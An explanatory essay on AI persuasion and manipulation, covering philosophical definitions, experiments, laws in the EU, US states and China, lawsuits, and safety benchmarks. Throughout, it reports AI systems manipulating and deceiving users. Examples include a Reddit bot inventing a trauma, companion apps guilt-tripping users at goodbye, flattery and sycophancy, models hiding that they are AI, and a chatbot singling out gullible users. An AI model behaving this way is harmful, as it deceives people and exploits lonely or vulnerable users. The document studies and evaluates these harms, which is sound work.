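According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, people's preferences shifted even when they had not chosen AI support. *Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study of sustained use, links AI companionship with less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Because people choose how much to use a companion, low well-being or a lack of contact could also lead them to use it more.

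Most people seldom discuss basic income with a chatbot. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 analysis of three collections of chats, also found that political conversations recur but are a minority. Everyday subjects give an operator far more chances to influence users. If someone asks for a recipe every evening, a food company can naturally recommend its products each time, and people using a shopping assistant already want recommendations. Low exposure limited covert political persuasion, but it would protect users much less on these topics.

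## When tailored or story-based influence is manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. A bot that invents a trauma to win an argument is manipulative on nearly all of their accounts, and an accurate, tailored health message that is open about its purpose is acceptable on most. The accounts differ most over a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay. Tailoring and storytelling are not manipulative in themselves on any of these accounts, but both can make manipulation easier to carry out and harder to notice.

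### What makes influence manipulative

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. Other versions of this idea describe manipulation as bypassing reason altogether, as an advertisement would if it could sell a drink through a message too brief to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. A test that requires bypassing reason altogether misses most everyday manipulation, because someone being guilt-tripped can still think and decide. Counting any influence that doesn't appeal to reason is too broad, since that would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

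In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware, and it usually works by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. In one of their examples, your friends know that you love martinis and that you worry about your weight. They post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the articles are true and you would agree that the decision was good.

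The hardest counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip that the target recognises. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who cannot resist it has been coerced, while a person who could resist but gives in has merely acted on bad reasons. Many people would still call the guilt trip manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of a subscription so tiring to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. He also objects that if manipulation ends once the victim notices it, the burden of preventing it falls on the victim.

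The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief or undeserved guilt. This account does not easily cover open pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone, because nobody is deceived. In 2020 Noggle broadened it to include attempts to induce any kind of mistake, and his 2025 version counts giving in against one's better judgement as such a mistake. Critics doubt that all pressure works by inducing mistakes.

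In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which covers both trickery and pressure. But people can play on a weakness openly. If your friends parade martinis in front of you because they know you find them hard to refuse, this seems to be manipulation under Rudinow's test, though Susser and colleagues consider it ordinary temptation.

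Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, which a chatbot may not have. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may be manipulative even though the site's owner never meant to trick anybody. He therefore proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the method is chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the person. This would apply to a reward model that picks whichever reply is most likely to change the user's mind. But Klenk's account has trouble with the job interview, since people dress up to make an impression rather than to reveal reasons.

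### How AI researchers draw the line

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Because this definition depends on the likely effects of a system's output, a system can manipulate someone without intending to.

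El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. A chatbot might give a user excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful even though the persuasion was rational. In their view, manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if she ends up better off. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite real health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

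Later definitions emphasise different features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses on exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) focuses on pursuing an undisclosed aim that the user has not agreed to.

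The choice of definition affects what researchers measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret instruction to promote one side. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or make things up.

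In the policy conversations, the researchers counted uses of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions on policy. Such tactics are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a conversation will be. The count also leaves out the model's secret aim. By the definition in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, even a conversation with none of the eight tactics would probably be manipulative, because the participant did not know that the model was promoting one side.

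### Four cases

The accounts can be compared on four cases. The first is a story about the user's future, written with the As-If Machine after she has agreed to take part. The second is the Reddit bot that posed as a victim of sexual abuse. The third is an AI companion that answers a goodbye by pleading that it exists only for the user. The fourth is a hypothetical health message in which a chatbot that knows the nurse smokes and is short of money tells her, correctly, what cigarettes cost her each year and how quitting would affect her health.

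| Is it manipulation if manipulation means... | Story about the user's future | Invented trauma | Companion's plea | Health message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason? | No | Not strictly | Only on a loose test | No |
| Hidden influence? | Not if the topic and aim are open | Yes | Not if the user sees what it is doing | Only if the sender hides its aim |
| Trickery? | Only if the story exaggerates the risk | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | No |
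| Deceiving or playing on a weakness? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it plays on loneliness | Only if her money worries count as a weakness |
| Indifference to reasons? | Depends on why the designer chose the plot | Yes | Yes, if its function is to keep her chatting | Only if the system chose it purely for its effect |

Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants in advance the general scenario of the story about their future, and participants could reject every suggestion, so it is hard to call the story manipulation. But the operator controls the scenario and how strongly the system steers, and could leave out the disclosure. The system also steers toward a plot that the user never sees, so a user who agrees to write a story has not agreed to everything the operator wants them to learn from it.

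The bot that invented a trauma deceived readers about what had happened and who was writing. It also took advantage of their reluctance to accuse a victim of lying. Only the strict bypassing test fails to classify this as manipulation, because a reader can reason carefully from false evidence, and that failure is a good reason to reject the test.

Susser and colleagues would probably not call the companion's plea manipulation if the user recognises it as an attempt to make her feel guilty. Noggle's test is whether the guilt is appropriate, and it isn't if nobody will be lonely when she leaves. A user who enjoys the fiction might answer that she pities the character as she would pity one in a film, though a film does not usually direct the viewer's pity at a decision in her own life, such as whether to go to bed.

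The model may not intend to keep her there and may only be imitating fiction. On Klenk's account, whether such pleas are manipulative depends on why the company's system produces them. If training favoured them because they lengthen conversations, they are manipulative even if nobody planned them.

If the nurse has asked for help to stop smoking, the health message hides nothing. But it would be manipulative if a maker of nicotine gum had paid for it, even though the figures would be just as accurate. Susser and colleagues argue that influence is hidden when it defeats assumptions people can usually rely on, and a patient normally assumes that health advice is for her benefit. Tone matters too. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a meal, when it could use the same data to give him useful nutritional advice.

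The main disagreement is over whether the influence is wrong because it is hidden or because of how it works on a person. This affects whether disclosure is enough. A clear notice about who paid for the health message would remove the main objection to it. A notice that the companion's pleas are meant to keep people chatting would remove the hidden-influence account's objection, but a lonely user might still feel guilty about leaving.

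### The case for and against tailoring

Few people consider it manipulative when teachers choose examples their pupils will understand, or when doctors explain the risks that matter to a particular patient. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that rational persuasion even requires some adaptation, since giving someone sound arguments in a language or technical vocabulary she cannot follow is not reasoning with her. They conclude that personalisation has "little inherent process harm", although it can strengthen manipulation, for instance when a system directs frightening messages at anxious people.

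Tailoring has added little to persuasion in most experiments, which weakens the fear that a personal profile makes a chatbot irresistible. But some ethical objections, such as the objection to trying to exploit someone's anxiety, apply even if the attempt fails.

One objection is that the user cannot see what the system left out. The car-sharing club's chatbot could truthfully tell the nurse about the repair bills she would avoid, but not mention that club cars are scarce at seven in the morning, when her shift ends. The scarcity bears directly on her decision, so leaving it out serves the club rather than her. Every answer has to leave something out, but that is no defence for selecting information to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not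 entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door.

Another objection is that the system has information about the user, who knows little about the system. A doctor also knows more about the patient than the patient knows about the doctor, but the patient usually knows what the doctor is there to do and can seek a second opinion. A chatbot's user may not know which remembered fact prompted an argument or who benefits from it. Susser and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The example still shows why it is more dangerous for a seller to know someone's mood than her shoe size.

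The knowledge may also become less reliable as the system uses it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a study of ethics in human-robot interaction, describes a loop in which personalised output changes what users do, and the system then treats the changed behaviour as evidence that its assumptions were right. A chatbot that sends the nurse alarming health stories might record that she reads them and infer that she likes being alarmed.

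Private claims can also escape public challenge, because rivals and journalists cannot read a million private chats the way they can read a poster. A campaign's chatbot could promise drivers cheaper parking and promise cyclists that the same car parks will close. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people cannot review the enormous number of conversations that users have with AI systems. Untailored chats have this problem too, but one leaked copy of an untailored message shows what everyone received, while a leaked tailored message shows only what one person was told.

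These objections are strong when a sender has its own agenda, and much weaker when someone asks for an explanation suited to her work or level of knowledge. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, influence can be ethical if it openly helps users towards their own goals and they know enough to refuse it. A tailored answer can meet these conditions. For transparency, users would have to be told the purpose of the message as well as the data used to tailor it, since the nurse could not learn from a list of remembered facts that the club had paid for the recommendation.

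### The case for and against stories

A story can show how a distant event would affect a particular person, which a table of statistics rarely does. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people what had worked well in the satellite experiment, people said in 34.7% of the substantive answers that they had discovered ways they relied on satellites. About a third of these answers concerned card and phone payments. One person had not expected to depend on satellites until the story described a night in their own life. These people had learned a reason to care about satellite security, so the story did not simply bypass their judgement.

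Stories also arouse feelings, but feelings can be part of good judgement. Someone who knows the death rate from a disease and feels nothing about it may have understood less than someone frightened by a patient's story. On Noggle's account, fear is faulty only if it doesn't fit the danger.

One vivid case can make a danger seem larger than it is. Suppose that for every 10,000 people who take a treatment, it prevents 50 hospital stays and causes one serious reaction. A chatbot could tell the true story of the person who had the reaction and never mention the 50 hospital stays prevented. Every sentence would be accurate, but many readers would misjudge the risk. Susser and colleagues note that people give more weight to evidence they can easily recall, and a manipulator can exploit this without lying.

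The same objection applies to a moving story about one of the 50 if the chatbot hides the risk of a reaction. An honest storyteller would give both figures so that readers have something to check the story against. That may not be enough, since earlier research found that a story could influence readers even after a warning that the case was unusual.

Whether a chatbot may invent a story depends on how it presents the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on the emotions in drama as an example of influence that may not be wrong, because the setting changes what people can reasonably object to. A chatbot has some of this freedom if it introduces Tomas the baker as a made-up example, but not if it presents him as its brother, because readers will then treat the story as evidence.

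Tailoring makes the problem of selection worse. A system with many true stories about a treatment could show a mother the one about a child and show a runner the one about an athlete who never raced again. Each would see the case most likely to frighten her, and neither would know how the system had chosen it.

### Consent, privacy and good intentions

Consent, privacy and the sender's aim raise separate questions. In the Zurich experiment, the system did not build profiles of the people who received generic replies, but they had not agreed to take part either. A person can also agree to a conversation and still object, on privacy grounds, to strangers reading it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, studied public transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people about conspiracy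 theories they believed. They warn that large collections of such conversations can contain personal disclosures.

A good aim does not settle either question, but it may affect whether manipulation is justified. Few philosophers believe that manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that there is always a moral reason against it, which more important reasons can outweigh. Suppose an AI companion pleads with a suicidal user to keep talking until an ambulance arrives. The plea may play on her guilt just as one designed to sell more messages would, but saving her life is a much better justification. An honest request would still be better if it kept her talking just as well.

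Correcting a false belief is a harder case because the need is usually less urgent. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed false or unsupported political beliefs with ChatGPT. By the end, 29% had switched to a more accurate belief. The researchers told participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson, although it was always ChatGPT. Believing it was a human expert made people change their beliefs more.

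A health agency could therefore correct more false beliefs if it passed its chatbot off as a doctor. Even if the agency's facts were accurate and its aim good, it would be asking people to trust expertise that did not exist. It would also have an honest alternative, since conversations with ChatGPT were persuasive without the false label, so the agency would have to justify the lie by the additional people it persuaded, not by everyone the chatbot helped.

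The agency's deception could also backfire if people discover it. Someone who accepted a correction because it seemed to come from a doctor may reject it after learning that there was no doctor. Goel argues that covert research such as the Zurich experiment has already damaged the public's trust in researchers. People who believe in conspiracy theories may be especially hard to win back. Wardle and colleagues found that those most invested in a theory often resisted the chatbot, and one objected that it was too quick to trust official sources. If such people discovered a secret official campaign to change their minds, they could cite it as a real conspiracy.

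## Laws and safeguards, and whether they work

The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that harm is hard to prove. Several US states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots, mostly to protect minors and people at risk of suicide. The most common legal requirement, telling users they are talking to an AI, has done little to reduce persuasion in experiments. Replacing a manipulative reply with a neutral one has worked better, but researchers have tested this on only a few replies.

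### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks either can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these elements are present:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
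- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies when a system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. Here too, the aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely.

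The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in February 2025, though only the courts can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if its provider never intended that, for example because the system learned manipulative techniques from human feedback. This could cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter gullible users. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up. Open persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains lawful. The guidelines do not normally count loneliness as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A regulator trying to protect a lonely adult would therefore usually have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique.

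### A companion's goodbye under the ban

Suppose the nurse says goodnight to her companion chatbot, Ivo, and it pleads that it exists only for her. The table compares the elements of the first ban with the results of the farewell study that De Freitas summarised.

| What a regulator would have to show | Evidence from the farewell study | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative technique | On five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative | Low |
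| That the technique was purposeful | The audit could not show whether companies had planned the replies | Moderate, since the guidelines do not require intent |
| An impaired ability to decide | Users could leave at any time, and many politely repeated that they were going | High |
| A decision she would not otherwise have made | People stayed 42 seconds after this plea and 16 after a neutral goodbye | Low for the average user, high for one person |
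| Significant harm | An extra 26 seconds | Very high |

Even if this happened every night for a year, the extra time would total only about 2.6 hours. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as months of lost sleep, and would have to show that the pleas caused it, rather than the user's loneliness or her enjoyment of the app. Internal records could show that a company kept the pleas because they lengthened conversations, which would help to prove the company's aim but not that the pleas harmed anyone.

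### Profiling and political advertising

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of personal data to tailor messages. People can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing. The GDPR also limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveal such facts indirectly. The GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions is less useful against tailored messages, because it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and choosing which message to show someone would rarely have such effects.

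Since October 2025, a separate regulation has restricted online political advertising. Advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data. A party that paid for a chatbot to canvass voters would probably have to follow these rules, but an unsponsored chatbot that gave slanted answers would be harder to classify as an advertisement.

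Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which could tighten consumer law on addictive design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any such law.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out and not to obstruct users who want to leave. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, and called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

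### Companion laws in US states

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency, but adults get much less protection against either.

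California's law, SB 243, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. It may not require one for someone who has downloaded a companion app and designed the character herself. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

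An early draft of the law, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding any user at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law omitted this requirement, which was the part of the draft most relevant to engagement.

From July 2027, a second California law, SB 1119, will require companies to complete a documented risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also provides for time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

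#### New York's list of banned features

New York signed the most detailed law on this kind of influence in October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. A chatbot may not, for instance:

- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- imply a personal relationship with the user;
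- make emotional appeals or present personal opinions;
- flatter the user;
- use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law is not yet in force, since its text sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave 1 June instead, and that an approval memo may have changed the date.

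Ivo's plea would be much easier to challenge under this law than under the EU's. If the nurse were 16, the plea would break at least two of the rules, and nobody would have to prove that it had harmed her. But the rules do not clearly cover the tactic that worked best in the farewell experiment, which was for the chatbot to say it had one more thing to tell the user. Saying this makes no emotional appeal and claims no relationship. The law bans optimising engagement only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

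Besides companion apps, the law also covers any other generative AI that responds to users in natural language and adapts to what they type, with narrow exceptions such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would affect homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. Companies have made similar arguments elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are helping to draft state laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

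Other critics object to the methods. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Congress has not settled the matter nationally. The House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some on chatbots and addictive design. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators had called the House package "toothless". At the end of October, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with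 kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Lawsuits and regulators' actions

The best-known case about a companion character is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which said it loved him and asked him to come home to it. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children engaged, and had failed to warn of the dangers.

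The company argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial examined whether the character's design had contributed to Setzer's death. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms.

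A later case concerns personalisation in a general assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, alleged that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner and constant agreement had made him dependent on it. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The states' claims rest on general consumer law, so they do not need a special law on chatbots to win.

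Regulators have also used privacy law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the app did not properly check users' ages. The fine was for how the company handled data, and the authority did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone.

### Does disclosure reduce influence?

Chatbots do not always disclose that they are AI when asked. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models roles such as bank adviser or companion and asked them questions that real people had written or spoken. When directly asked whether they were an AI, text models said so between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1. When models were instructed not to disclose that they were AI, even the best disclosed it less than 30% of the time.

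Many users would never ask whether they are talking to an AI. Of the questions and replies people came up with for these situations, only 31% asked directly, while others tested the speaker by requesting a video call or asking about marriage. A permanent notice on the screen is therefore a better safeguard than relying on the model to answer honestly.

Even a notice that everyone sees may not make the chatbot less persuasive. In earlier experiments, AI labels made stories less persuasive but did not weaken arguments. In the headset experiment, telling people about the sensors lowered their ratings of the chatbot more clearly than it reduced the chatbot's influence on their opinions.

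Disclosing the purpose should help more, since readers can discount a paid recommendation. But in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made people much better at spotting the promoted books without clearly reducing how often they chose them. Most of those who noticed the promotion may have liked the book anyway, or the sales pitch may have worked despite the label.

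The evidence for forbidding false identities is better, since the people in Goel's account changed their beliefs more when they thought ChatGPT was a human expert. Labelling the chatbot honestly removes that advantage, even if it does not reduce the rest of the chatbot's influence.

### Memory controls and sensitive traits

Visible, editable memory lets users correct mistakes and delete facts they do not want a company to use. No experiment described here tested whether this makes them harder to influence. In two long trials, memory added little or nothing to people's attachment to a chatbot, which suggests that the average effect would be small. Deleting a profile might do more to reduce sycophancy, which rose in several models when they had a user's profile. But users cannot delete details that ChatGPT uses and leaves out of its summary.

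New York's 12-hour rule goes further by banning most personal memory for minors. It could prevent a companion from using a teenager's old confidences to make her feel guilty. It could also prevent a chatbot from considering that she mentioned self-harm yesterday, because the text makes no exception for safety. Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, by contrast, require providers to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A company operating in all four states may have to consider a teenager's earlier crisis in one state and ignore it in another.

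The evidence on limits to inferring sensitive traits has a similar gap. Anthropic's separate switch for sensitive topics protects privacy, but researchers have not compared how persuasive Claude is with the switch on and off. Removing a label from a profile may not stop a chatbot from singling out users with that trait, since the chatbot in simulations by Williams and colleagues could identify gullible users from other clues.

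### Break reminders and better replies

California's three-hour reminder will rarely appear for someone who uses a companion in short sessions. If the nurse talks to Ivo for 40 minutes every night, she spends more than 240 hours a year with him and never sees the reminder. It is better suited to a teenager who role-plays all afternoon, but users could easily dismiss it, and none of the companion studies described earlier tested whether reminders make people stop.

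The evidence for changing the chatbot's replies is stronger. The farewell experiment in effect tested this safeguard, and people who got a neutral goodbye left sooner. People who discussed a quarrel with a less sycophantic chatbot were also more willing to repair the relationship. These safeguards don't depend on the user noticing a warning and acting on it. However, they reduce engagement somewhat, so companies have less reason to adopt them voluntarily.

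### How developers test for manipulation

A test before release can measure whether a model can change minds or whether it tends to use manipulative tactics. The results can differ. When Google DeepMind instructed Gemini to manipulate people, its tactics changed much more than its effect on their policy opinions.

Developers also disagree about how seriously to treat the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks and said it would deal with it mainly through its usage rules. Its earlier tests of persuasion included one in which a model tried to persuade another model to give it money. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent framework.

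Testing persuasion on a simulated user is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 700 conversations in which a model tries to change the opinion, outlook or behaviour of a simulated client, whose detailed personality it cannot see. After three rounds, another copy of the model that plays the client scores the result from 1 to 9. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, averaged 5.79 for persuasive effect.

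In one test, the researchers gave the persuader the simulated client's profile, and its scores for persuasive effect rose by an average of 18%. But the client was following that same profile, so the persuader knew in advance what should work. With real people in the Levers study, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by only about 5%. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that tests with simulated clients overstate the value of a profile.

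Han and colleagues checked their simulated clients against people. Five volunteers had 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them then did the same. The average scores were similar, but scores for the paired conversations correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50. The simulation may therefore be adequate for ranking models but a poor guide to what would persuade a particular person.

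#### Testing companions under pressure

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companion characters in 1,300 situations. A simulated user had instructions to push the companion toward a specific harm, such as manipulation, control or encouraging self-harm, and the companion was not told about the test. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations became unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Averaged across conversation lengths, the unsafe rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B.

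This is a good reason to test more than the first reply, but it does not prove that a long relationship weakens a model's safeguards, because a longer conversation also has more chances to go wrong. If each turn had an independent 9.8% risk, about half of the seven-turn conversations would have become unsafe. The rates also do not measure how often ordinary users encounter harm, because the researchers chose the simulated user that provoked the most failures.

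Liao and colleagues used the failures to train a filter that detects harmful replies from AI companions. It scored 68 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy across categories, compared with 37 for a general safety filter. The new filter still makes many errors, and the study did not measure whether it benefits users.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika itself instead of a bare model. They used nine simulated users, who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community. Each user first exchanged 40 messages with Replika to build a history. In the 1,674 exchanges collected, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, often because they mirrored or normalised something dangerous the user had said.

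A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and the simulated users scored in the expected range on standard questionnaires. But a model can fill in a depression questionnaire convincingly without reacting to a companion as a depressed person would. The researchers also chose a model that would stay in character without safety interruptions, but a real user might change the subject, fall silent or call a friend.

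Simulated users are also probably less varied than real ones. *REALITYTEST* compared questions written by people with questions written mostly by a model. The average difference in meaning between pairs of questions was 0.85 for the human questions and 0.53 for the others. A developer that tests only on machine-written messages could miss the phrasing that makes its chatbot fail, and phrasing affected disclosure more than the choice of model did.

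Rare users are the hardest for tests to cover. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed a chatbot that targeted a small minority of users. A developer could look for such targeting by running the same request with many different user profiles and comparing the replies, since an average over all users would hide it. To find out whether the differences change anyone's mind, the developer would still have to test them on consenting participants.
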